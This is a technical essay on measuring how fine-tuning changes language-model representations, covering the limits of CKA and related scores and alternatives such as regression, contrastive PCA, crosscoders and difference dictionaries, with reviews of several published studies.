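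The comparison between checkpoints 5 and 10, by contrast, could hide a large change. Its CKA of 0.96 makes the layer seem nearly converged by checkpoint 5. The other 100 directions are stable in this example, but if training had replaced all of them between the two checkpoints, the score would still have been 0.92, because both checkpoints contain the new direction.

SVCCA would stay at 0.99 or above throughout this example because it gives equal weight to every component it keeps. It would not show a false transition, but its score would also barely change in response to the new feature.

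CKA and NBS don't change when all activations grow by the same factor, but they do change when the growth is uneven. The average size of the activations isn't enough to tell which kind of growth has occurred. In the example, the total variance doubles by checkpoint 10, and CKA with checkpoint 0 is 0.10. If every activation had instead become 41% larger, the total variance would also have doubled, but CKA would be 1. Plotting the largest few eigenvalues at each checkpoint would distinguish the two cases.

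### Late layers in fine-tuned models

When researchers compare a base model with its fine-tune layer by layer, the late layers usually seem to change most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, question answering and translation. The largest changes, as measured by CKA, occurred in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

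Li and colleagues describe these changes as "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9", which could refer to CKA itself or to the drop from 1. Either reading is compatible with a fine-tune that lost nothing. In a layer with 100 equal shared directions, adding one new direction lowers CKA to between 0.7 and 0.9 if its variance is 5% to 10% of the total shared variance. To lower CKA to between 0.1 and 0.3, its variance would have to be 32% to 100% of that total. Li and colleagues report no variances or spectra, so readers can't check whether this happened.

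They also asked whether the layers that change most also matter most for the task. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if a connection between two components carried activity from a corrupted input, such as a review with its sentiment words masked. The method finds connections that matter, since corrupting the 400 highest-ranked ones reduced the models' performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random ones.

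Importance was concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that how much a layer changes is only weakly correlated with its importance. But their main comparison uses changes in attention patterns, and they don't report a correlation between CKA and importance.

Even a weak correlation would not mean that the important components stayed the same. The activations after a block are the sum of everything the blocks have added so far. If fine-tuning makes block 10 write a new feature, that feature remains in all later layers unless another block removes it. CKA at a late layer therefore reflects changes from many blocks, whereas each importance score belongs to a single component. The largest drop in CKA could be in a different layer from the most important components even if fine-tuning had changed only those components.

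### Patching the layer that changed most

Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-following models on harmful medical advice, so that the models played down symptoms and discouraged people from seeking care. They then intervened at the layer where CKA with the original model was lowest. In the smallest model, a Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, CKA stayed high in the early layers but dropped in the last three, most of all in the third from last.

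This profile correlated at 0.99 with the profiles for paraphrased prompts and for other training seeds. Such stability makes a chance result unlikely, but a dominant direction that appears in every run would produce an equally stable profile.

Replacing the harmful model's activations at the third-to-last layer with those of the original model raised the safety rating of its answers from 1.97 to 3.73 on a five-point scale, with another language model as judge. The original model scored 3.57. The replacement also made the harmful model recommend urgent care 11.8 percentage points more often on 93 prompts about urgent symptoms. Replacing activations at the third layer instead had no significant effect.

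This shows that the difference between the models at that late layer matters for behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that CKA identified the right layer. Only two fine-tuned blocks act on the patched activations after a patch at the third-to-last layer, whereas nearly all of them do after a patch at the third layer and can recreate the harmful behaviour. Late patches should therefore work better than early ones regardless of which layer contains the decisive change. Patching a neighbouring late layer with a higher CKA would have been a better control.

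Patching also can't identify the cause of the low score, because it simultaneously restores whatever the fine-tune lost, deletes whatever it gained and resets every variance. Ciaperoni and colleagues say that CKA only localises a difference and doesn't provide causal evidence.

The CKA scores in the profile may each compare only the tokens within one prompt, since a figure caption describes them as averages over prompts. If so, each comparison has very few rows. With 30 tokens and a participation ratio of 10 in each model, the chance level is already 0.34. Centring within a prompt would also remove any feature that is constant across it, such as a signal that the prompt is about an emergency.

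### Noisy labels and altered structure

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on data containing wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical mistakes. It argues that a low CKA is "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the representation relates the samples to one another.

CKA was between 0.11 and 0.42 when comparing clean models with noisy ones, and at least 0.890 when comparing clean models trained with different random seeds. Ordinary variation between training runs therefore does not explain the low scores. Neither does bias from having too few inputs, which normally raises standard CKA. The low scores prove that the clean and noisy models' Gram matrices are not proportional.

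The word "fundamentally" is too strong, because reweighting alone could produce these values, as in Yamins and Nayebi's example of duplicated units. If two features have variances in a ratio of 4.5 to 1 in one model and 1 to 4.5 in the other, CKA is 0.42. With ratios of 18 to 1 and 1 to 18, it is 0.11.

Wrong labels could well cause reweighting. A sentiment classifier trained on clean labels can assign 99% probability to its answer, or log-odds of 4.6. If 40% of the training labels are flipped at random, the best it can do is assign 60%, or log-odds of 0.4. The output is close to a linear function of the last layer, so the simplest way to become less confident is to move the two classes closer together. Shrinking the distance between them 11-fold would divide the variance between them by about 130, and the model could still classify every review correctly.

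Suppose that the direction separating the classes holds half the variance in the clean model, and that 50 other directions hold 1% each. If the noisy model shrinks the first direction in this way and leaves the rest alone, CKA between the two is 0.19. (The calculation is only illustrative, because the study selected influential examples to flip instead of random ones.)

With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2's accuracy depended heavily on the random seed. One run reached 95.7%, slightly better than its clean counterpart, another reached 83.5%, and a third fell to 27.2%. These accuracies alone can't show whether a low CKA score reflects damage to the task. Comparing the runs' CKA would test this, since a low score for the 95.7% run could not be a sign of such damage, but the paper doesn't give scores for each seed.

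It divides the test samples by whether the noisy model changed its answer. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% of labels flipped, CKA in the last layer was 0.612 on reviews where the answer stayed the same and 0.260 where it changed. This gap may not mean that low CKA goes with changed behaviour, because selecting samples by their answers also changes the variances. If the noisy model mostly switched from "positive" to "negative", the clean model had called nearly all the reviews in the second group positive. The direction that separates the classes would barely vary within that group, and a large shared component would disappear from the score.

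A model that swapped the two labels would give the wrong answer to every review, but its CKA with the clean model could still be 1, because CKA squares correlations, which removes their sign.

The data in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* support the conclusion that noisy labels change representations far more than a new random seed does, mostly in later layers. The paper reports neither variances nor spectra, so its data can't show whether the noisy models lost information, gained it or reweighted it.

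### Tasks with different spectra

Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) report spectra in *SliceFine*, though apparently only for the starting model. Their method fine-tunes a few rows or columns of each weight matrix, called a slice, and freezes the rest. In one experiment, they trained the language model RoBERTa-base for 100 steps on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. They then fine-tuned it on six tasks with slices of 1, 3, 5 or 7 rows or columns, and measured CKA with the starting model.

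CKA in the last layer stayed high for the paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP. For SST-2 (sentiment) and CoLA (grammatical acceptability), CKA fell as the slices became wider, especially in the upper layers. A few principal components explained over 85% of the variance on MRPC and QQP, while SST-2 and CoLA needed more components. Kowsher and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had most of what it needed for the paraphrase tasks and had to change more for the others.

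The spectra also affect CKA directly, because a new feature lowers it more when the existing variance is spread over more directions. CKA would therefore differ somewhat between tasks even if fine-tuning had added the same share of variance in each. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the models' predictions also moved further from the starting model's on SST-2 and CoLA, and comparing predictions doesn't use the spectrum of the hidden layers.

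Comparing slice widths within one task avoids the problem, since the inputs and the starting spectrum are the same. The drop in CKA with wider slices on SST-2 must then come from the fine-tuned models. The likely cause is that wider slices changed the activations more. Concentration is an unlikely cause, because training a single row or column changes a matrix's output along only one direction at a time, while a wider slice can spread the change over more directions, which by itself would raise CKA. The spectra of the fine-tuned models would show whether the larger change added variance or redistributed it.

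*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the participation ratio in image classifiers before and after fine-tuning. It also measures the effective number of shared dimensions, which equals CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios. The paper describes a regime in which fine-tuning lowers the participation ratio and nearly all the remaining dimensions come from pretraining. The number of shared dimensions should then be close to the fine-tuned model's participation ratio.

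The table lists these numbers for the three fine-tunes from the refusal example, which all have a CKA of about 0.7. The base model's participation ratio is 2.88.

| Fine-tune | Participation ratio | Shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a feature | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Gained a feature | 3.65 | 2.30 |
| Same features, reweighted | 2.00 | 1.68 |

The gained feature now stands out because it raises the participation ratio. The lost feature and the reweighting are still practically indistinguishable. But a gained feature does not always raise the ratio. If the new refusal feature had a variance of 30 instead of 7, it would dominate the layer and the ratio would fall to 1.86. The shared dimensions would then drop to 0.53, far below the participation ratio, so comparing the two numbers would still reveal the gain.

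### Shifts that centring removes

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour through a shift that changes none of the scores in these studies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The study averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at each of the first five token positions, over 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

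Those averages showed what the models had learned. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its average difference corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty", and adding it to the model's activations turned a joke about a barista into one about cats. An automated investigator with access to this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only prompt the models.

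If fine-tuning adds the same vector m to every input's activation pattern, only the column means change, so centring removes m whatever its size. CKA, NBS, CCA and both regression scores are then 1, and Procrustes distance is 0. Euclidean distances between inputs stay the same even without centring, because m cancels in the subtraction. Correlation distances do change without centring, unless m raises every unit equally.

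The choice of rows in the matrix determines how much of the shift centring removes. With one vector per prompt, always from the same position, centring removes the average shift at that position completely. If the researcher pools all tokens, as Li and colleagues did, centring removes only the average shift over all positions. A shift of length c on the first five tokens of every 100-token text would then leave a variance of about 0.05c². The same fine-tune could therefore have a CKA of nearly 1 in one study and a much lower CKA in another.

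These shifts affect the model's behavior. Removing them made the fine-tuned models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Ciaperoni and colleagues likewise made their harmful medical model safer by subtracting a multiple of one fixed vector at the third-to-last layer. For any given set of inputs, CKA between the steered and unsteered activations at that layer is exactly 1.

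Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shifts, so they may be weaker in models with broader fine-tuning. Because a fine-tuned model has the same units as its base model, a researcher can easily check for the shifts by subtracting one model's column means from the other's before centring.

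## Telling lost shared structure from added unshared variance

Most published comparisons report only one score, so they don't establish the cause of a low CKA. A few more measurements on the same activations can narrow down the possible causes. Researchers also disagree about whether a feature that only one network has should lower a similarity score.

### Should unshared variance count?

The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the classic argument that it should in *Features of Similarity* (1977). In his contrast model, similarity rises with the features that two things have in common and falls with the features that only one of them has:

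similarity = θ · f(common) − a · f(first only) − b · f(second only)

Here f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, a and b are weights that can differ between tasks. Tversky also described a ratio version:

f(common) / (f(common) + a · f(first only) + b · f(second only))

With variance as f, a = 1 and b = 0, this is the regression score R²(X from Y).

Without a penalty for unshared variance, a small network would score 1 against a much larger one that contained all its features and a thousand others. The score would then measure containment, which isn't what most people mean by similarity.

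This argument supports penalizing unshared variance, but not the particular penalty in CKA. Variance adds up over uncorrelated features, so 7 units of unshared variance lower Tversky's ratio by the same amount whether they are in one feature or spread over seven. In the refusal example, CKA was 0.71 when the new variance was in one feature and 0.94 when the same variance was spread over seven.

Kornblith and colleagues have a separate reason for giving large directions more weight. Distances between activation patterns depend mainly on the large principal components, and these distances have practical uses. Style transfer, for example, compares images in a network's activation space to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. A large new direction changes which inputs have similar activations, so on this view it should also change the score.

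Lampinen and colleagues reply that variance is a poor proxy for importance, as their networks with an easy and a hard feature showed. They accept that the difference in variance is real and has consequences, such as how far one must push the activations to change an answer, but they object to what researchers infer from it. Researchers who study whatever produces the strongest signal may keep finding the same simple features and miss others that matter as much.

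Unshared variance can be signal rather than noise. Neuroscientists often use one person's brain activity to predict another's, and treat the accuracy of that prediction as a ceiling on how well any model could do. But two people may compute the same thing in ways that don't map linearly onto each other. In recordings of brain activity during language comprehension, a few dimensions are common to everyone, but most of the reliable variance within each person lies outside them.

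Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate step looks meaningless to anyone without the key. Two systems could do the same calculation under different keys and share almost no linearly predictable variance. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason real networks use simpler formats.

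Ignoring variance altogether doesn't solve the problem, because noisy directions then count as much as any others. The small network with an easy and a hard feature has only two outputs, so at most two directions of its last hidden layer can affect them. A measure that weights all directions equally would mostly compare directions that have no effect on the outputs.

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, do not choose a single measure, because different measures support different inferences. In their example, one system encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and the other has the reverse proportions. This resembles Yamins and Nayebi's duplicated units. The two systems are identical under regression but very dissimilar under RSA. With 100 neurons of equal variance, CKA is 0.02.

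They advise trying several measures and checking whether the conclusion holds, but in their example the disagreement between measures is the most useful result. An R² of 1 in both directions with a CKA of 0.02 means that the two systems have the same features with different weights, which neither score could establish alone. They also recommend symmetric measures for simply describing how alike two systems are, while acknowledging that such measures hide which system contains more. Researchers comparing a base model with its fine-tune usually want to know which one contains more.

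### Similarity as information in each direction

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) starts by defining two representations as equivalent if neither adds information about the input once the other is known. This means that the mutual information between the input and each representation, conditional on the other representation, is zero.

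Taken literally, the definition is too generous. A network that never discards anything preserves all the information in its input at every layer, so any two such networks would be equivalent. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a similarity measure for a related reason. Almudévar and Ortega therefore count only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. If the predictors are linear and the loss is squared error, the score is the lower of the two regression scores:

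similarity = min(R²(X from Y), R²(Y from X))

Among the three fine-tunes with a CKA of about 0.7, this score separates the reweighted one from the other two. But it can't distinguish lost shared structure from added unshared variance, because it keeps only the smaller of the two numbers. Reporting both numbers avoids this problem.

The result depends on the family of predictors. If the map may only rotate and rescale, the score equals NBS squared in both directions, and the reweighted fine-tune gets 0.82 instead of 1. A more flexible family can only raise the score. A very flexible family is uninformative unless the researcher tests the map on new inputs, because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out, some nonlinear map will probably fit any two high-dimensional representations.

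Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Among the fully connected networks, the rotate-and-rescale score explained 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA, but 65% in SVCCA. They conclude that CKA and RSA are proxies for usable information. But a close relationship across thousands of pairs doesn't guarantee that CKA is a good proxy for any one pair, especially if the two layers differ by one concentrated feature. The study also included no Transformers.

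They also prove that two equivalent representations support every task equally well, but the proof requires exact equivalence. Both regression scores divide by total variance, so a fine-tuned model that lost a feature accounting for 1% of the variance would score 0.99 even if that feature controlled refusals. The definition therefore handles reweighting but doesn't resolve Lampinen and colleagues' objection.

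### What activations don't determine

Two models with identical activations can still respond differently to further training. *The Geometry of Updates* proves this for the output layer, whose weights turn the last hidden activations into scores for each possible answer. For one example, the gradient of these weights is the product of the activation vector and the error vector, which is the difference between the predicted and the correct answer. CKA, RSA and SVCCA use only the activations, so they leave out the error.

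The proof considers two tasks that use the same frozen network on the same inputs but have no answers in common. The activations are identical, so any measure based on them gives the same score as it would for a task compared with itself. But the errors fall on different outputs, so the two tasks update entirely different weights. Similarly, if fine-tuning changes only the output layer, the hidden activations match the base model's exactly, but the errors, and therefore the updates, may differ.

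One of the paper's experiments kept the prompt fixed and varied the word a language model had to give as its label. The aim was to choose the best source of training data for a target task. Using activation similarity led to the correct choice 20% of the time, no better than chance, while using a method that also included the errors did so 66.7% of the time.

The theorem compares tasks, not pairs of networks, and covers only the output layer. The paper explicitly does not claim that CKA is always uninformative about training. On one image model, CKA correlated at 0.43 with how well the output-layer updates agreed.

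### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher compares one layer of a base model with the same layer of its fine-tune, using 20,000 prompts and one vector per prompt. The layer has 768 units, and the features in the table below are uncorrelated. The researcher has only the activations, not the table.

| Features | Variance in the base model | Variance in the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant feature | 30 | 30 |
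| Ten features that stayed the same | 2 each | 2 each |
| Ten features that grew | 2 each | 4 each |
| Ten features that disappeared | 1 each | 0 |
| One new refusal feature | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 110 |

CKA is 0.84. This could pass for a mild change, although fine-tuning removed ten features, strengthened ten and added one.

**Total variance and spectrum.** The total variance rises from 80 in the base model to 110 in the fine-tune. The base model's largest components have variances of 30, 2 and 2, and the fine-tune's have 30, 20 and 4. The spectrum doesn't show whether the component with variance 20 is new, because amplifying an old feature from 2 to 20 would produce much the same spectrum. Centring also removes any constant shift, so the researcher should compare the column means separately.

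The CKA numerator (divided by n²) is 1,020 between the two models, compared with 990 for the base model with itself. As with covariance in brain imaging, adding only unshared variance would not change the numerator, while losing features would lower it. Here the ten lost features lower it by 10, but the ten strengthened ones raise it by 40, so the net rise hides the loss. Because the numerator also depends on scale, a fall suggests loss only if the overall scale has stayed the same, and a rise doesn't rule out loss.

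Regressing each network's activations on the other's can help separate lost structure from added variance. The fine-tune predicts 88% of the base model's variance, which suggests that it lost some of the base model's structure. The base model predicts 82% of the fine-tune's variance, which suggests that the fine-tune also added some of its own. Noise in the shared directions could also lower both figures. Computing R² for each principal component is more informative than computing the total. It is 0 for the fine-tune's component with variance 20 and for the base model's ten smallest components. Per-component values can also reveal the loss of a small feature that the total would hide, since losing one feature with variance 0.1 would leave the overall R² at 0.999.

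The regression needs far more prompts than units, and the researcher should measure R² on held-out prompts. If R² were measured on the same 1,000 prompts used for the fit, 768 unrelated units would appear to explain about 77% of a target's variance.

The dominant feature accounts for 38% of the base model's variance but 91% of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so it largely determines CKA. Removing it lowers CKA to 0.52. The safest way to remove it is to take the base model's first principal component as a column of 20,000 values and regress that column out of every unit in both models.

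Deleting the largest component of each model separately can remove what changed between them. If the refusal feature had a variance of 40, it would be the fine-tune's largest component, and the researcher would delete it. There is also no natural point at which to stop deleting components. Each further removal leaves a score that describes less of the layer, and none of these scores would reflect a change in the removed components.

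Regressing each representation on the other splits it into a predictable part and a residual. The base model's residual has a variance of 10, spread evenly over ten directions, while the fine-tuned model's has a variance of 20 in a single direction. The predictable parts contain the same features, so a CKA below 1 between them means that the two models weight those features differently.

If every feature is either fully predictable or not predictable at all, CKA is the product of three factors. One is the CKA between the two models' predictable parts. The other two are ratios, one for each model, of the norm of the predictable part's covariance matrix to the norm of the whole representation's covariance matrix.

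| | All directions | Without the dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for what the base model lost | 0.995 | 0.94 |
| Factor for what the fine-tune gained | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Factor for reweighting | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| CKA (the product) | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The new refusal feature accounts for most of the drop in CKA. Losing ten features lowers CKA very little, which reflects how CKA works more than how serious the loss is.

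When the shared directions contain noise, the product of the factors no longer equals CKA. For two single units with a correlation of 0.8, CKA is 0.64, but the factors multiply to 0.26. A mismatch is therefore a sign that the split isn't clean. Researchers also should not compute CKA between the two residuals. Each residual is supposed to contain what the other network lacks, yet in the single-unit case the residuals have a correlation of −0.8. This negative correlation arises because each residual is calculated by subtracting the other unit's prediction.

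The next table shows how each cause would look on its own, with the overall scale unchanged.

| Measurement | Lost feature | Added feature in a new direction | Reweighting | Noise in shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the fine-tune | falls | rises | either | rises |
| CKA numerator | falls | unchanged | either | unchanged |
| R², base model from fine-tune | below 1 | 1 | 1 | below 1 |
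| R², fine-tune from base model | 1 | below 1 | 1 | below 1 |
| CKA of the predictable parts | 1 | 1 | below 1 | below 1 |

**Finding out what the residual does.** None of these numbers shows whether the residual is a useful feature or an accident of training. A researcher can start by reading the prompts with the largest residuals. If most of them are harmful requests, a linear probe can test whether the residual separates harmful from harmless requests on new prompts. A successful probe shows only that the residual contains this information. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher can subtract the residual from the fine-tune's activations and see whether refusals stop. For the base model's residual, the researcher can add the lost features back to the fine-tune and see whether an old ability returns.

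Interventions have limits too. They test only the directions an earlier analysis found, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, so a feature the regression missed stays untested. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms, making one of several causes look like the only one.

The researcher should also check whether the feature is new. If a small nonlinear network can predict it from the base model's activations on new prompts, fine-tuning may only have made existing information easier to read.

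### Contrastive principal component analysis

Some methods skip the overall score and look directly for directions that matter more in one dataset than in another. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, search for the direction v with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset:

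maximise vᵀΣ_target v − α · vᵀΣ_background v

The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of Σ_target − αΣ_background. When α is 0, they are the ordinary principal components of the target data. As α grows, they move towards directions in which the background has no variance.

In one demonstration, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The ordinary principal components mostly described the grass. With other pictures of grass as the background and α set to 2, the images separated into zeros and ones. Pictures of the sky worked about as well, so the background needn't match exactly.

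For a fine-tune, the base model is a natural background. Both datasets must have the same coordinates, so the method can't compare different architectures but suits two models with the same units. Suppose every feature in the worked example keeps its own direction. The dominant feature then comes first when α is below 1/3, and the refusal feature comes first above that. At α = 1, the contrast is 20 for the refusal feature, 2 for each strengthened feature, 0 for each unchanged feature and −1 for each lost feature. Swapping the target and background finds the lost features.

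Contrastive PCA uses only the two models' covariance matrices, not the pairing of their activations by prompt, so it can't distinguish a new feature from an amplified one. If fine-tuning had raised an old feature's variance from 2 to 22, the contrast at α = 1 would also be 20. Regression on the paired activations would distinguish the two cases.

The choice of α is another weakness. Abid and colleagues try 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, group the results and let the user inspect one from each group. They give no significance test. According to *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025), this parameter is why few researchers have adopted the method.

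Another approach is to maximise the ratio of the two variances, which is a generalised eigenvalue problem. *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) treats contrastive methods this way. A simple ratio needs no α, but it is infinite in any direction where the background has no variance. A new feature with a variance of 0.001 in such a direction would therefore rank equally with the refusal feature, which has a variance of 20.

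### Dictionaries trained on both models

Principal components often mix several features, so interpretability researchers also use sparse autoencoders. These learn a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and reconstruct each activation pattern from the few latents that are active on it. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues extended this to pairs of models with the crosscoder, in which each latent has one level of activity for both models but a separate direction in each. When the pair is a base model and its fine-tune, a latent whose direction in the base model has a length near zero appears to exist only in the fine-tune.

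Many of these apparent discoveries are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. The penalty on each active latent increases with the sum of its two lengths, which can cause errors in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the crosscoder's penalty removes a feature from the model where it is weaker. As a rough illustration, suppose a feature has a length of 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and the penalty takes 1 off each. The lengths become 3 and 0, so the feature looks new and its reweighting appears as unshared variance, even though fine-tuning only amplified it.

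In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate latent for each model. The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors either way, so using two latents instead of one doesn't increase it. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their test for these errors, latent scaling, uses regression to find what multiple of a latent's contribution in the chat model best fits the base model's activations. Dividing this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. Running the regression separately on what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed shows which of the two errors occurred.

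Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and its chat version. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the most active latents in each batch. This rule doesn't directly push lengths towards zero, and two latents for one concept would take two of the limited places. Most chat-only latents in this version passed. The thresholds were fairly lenient, since a latent could pass even if it appeared in the base model's reconstruction at up to half its strength in the chat model's.

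They also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other half.

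Some of the latents were quite specific. One activated on requests for harmful instructions, while another did not activate on a question about building a bomb but activated strongly when a user expressed dislike of French people. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so a comparison that leaves out those markers could miss much of what chat training added.

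Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part they captured. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Under the definition used here, an old concept that has changed in this way can also produce unshared variance, because its activity no longer matches across prompts. Neither the crosscoder nor the regression scores show whether fine-tuning created the concept.

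### Dictionaries of differences

A simpler alternative is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tune's and train a sparse autoencoder on the result. Jacob and Santiago did this for the same pair of Gemma models in *SAE on activation differences*, a two-week project whose findings they call preliminary.

Subtraction cancels anything that is identical in both models, but the difference still mixes loss, gain and reweighting. In the worked example, assuming again that each feature keeps its direction, the difference has a variance of about 33, of which the refusal feature contributes 20, the ten lost features 10, and the ten strengthened ones about 3.4 in total. Subtraction also detects changes that do not affect CKA. If the dominant feature turned by 10 degrees into an unused direction, the difference would gain about 0.9 units of variance, while CKA and both regression scores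 would stay the same.

Jacob and Santiago looked for latents that explained specific differences in the two models' behaviour. They chose tokens on which the models made very different predictions, estimated how much each latent contributed to the gap, and changed the activations along the direction of the latent with the largest estimated contribution. In one refusal, this halved the gap on the chosen token.

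Another latent seemed to suppress a phrase. After a greeting that offered help with any questions, a hybrid of the two models added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent's direction reduced this to 2%. Fine-tuning can therefore add variance that suppresses an old behaviour. A researcher who sees the behaviour disappear might conclude that the model had lost a feature, when the feature could still be intact but suppressed.

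These examples come from a few hand-picked contexts and don't show how many of the 18,000 or so latents have a clear role. Jacob and Santiago found that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways to isolate each change, and suggested comparing checkpoints that are closer together.
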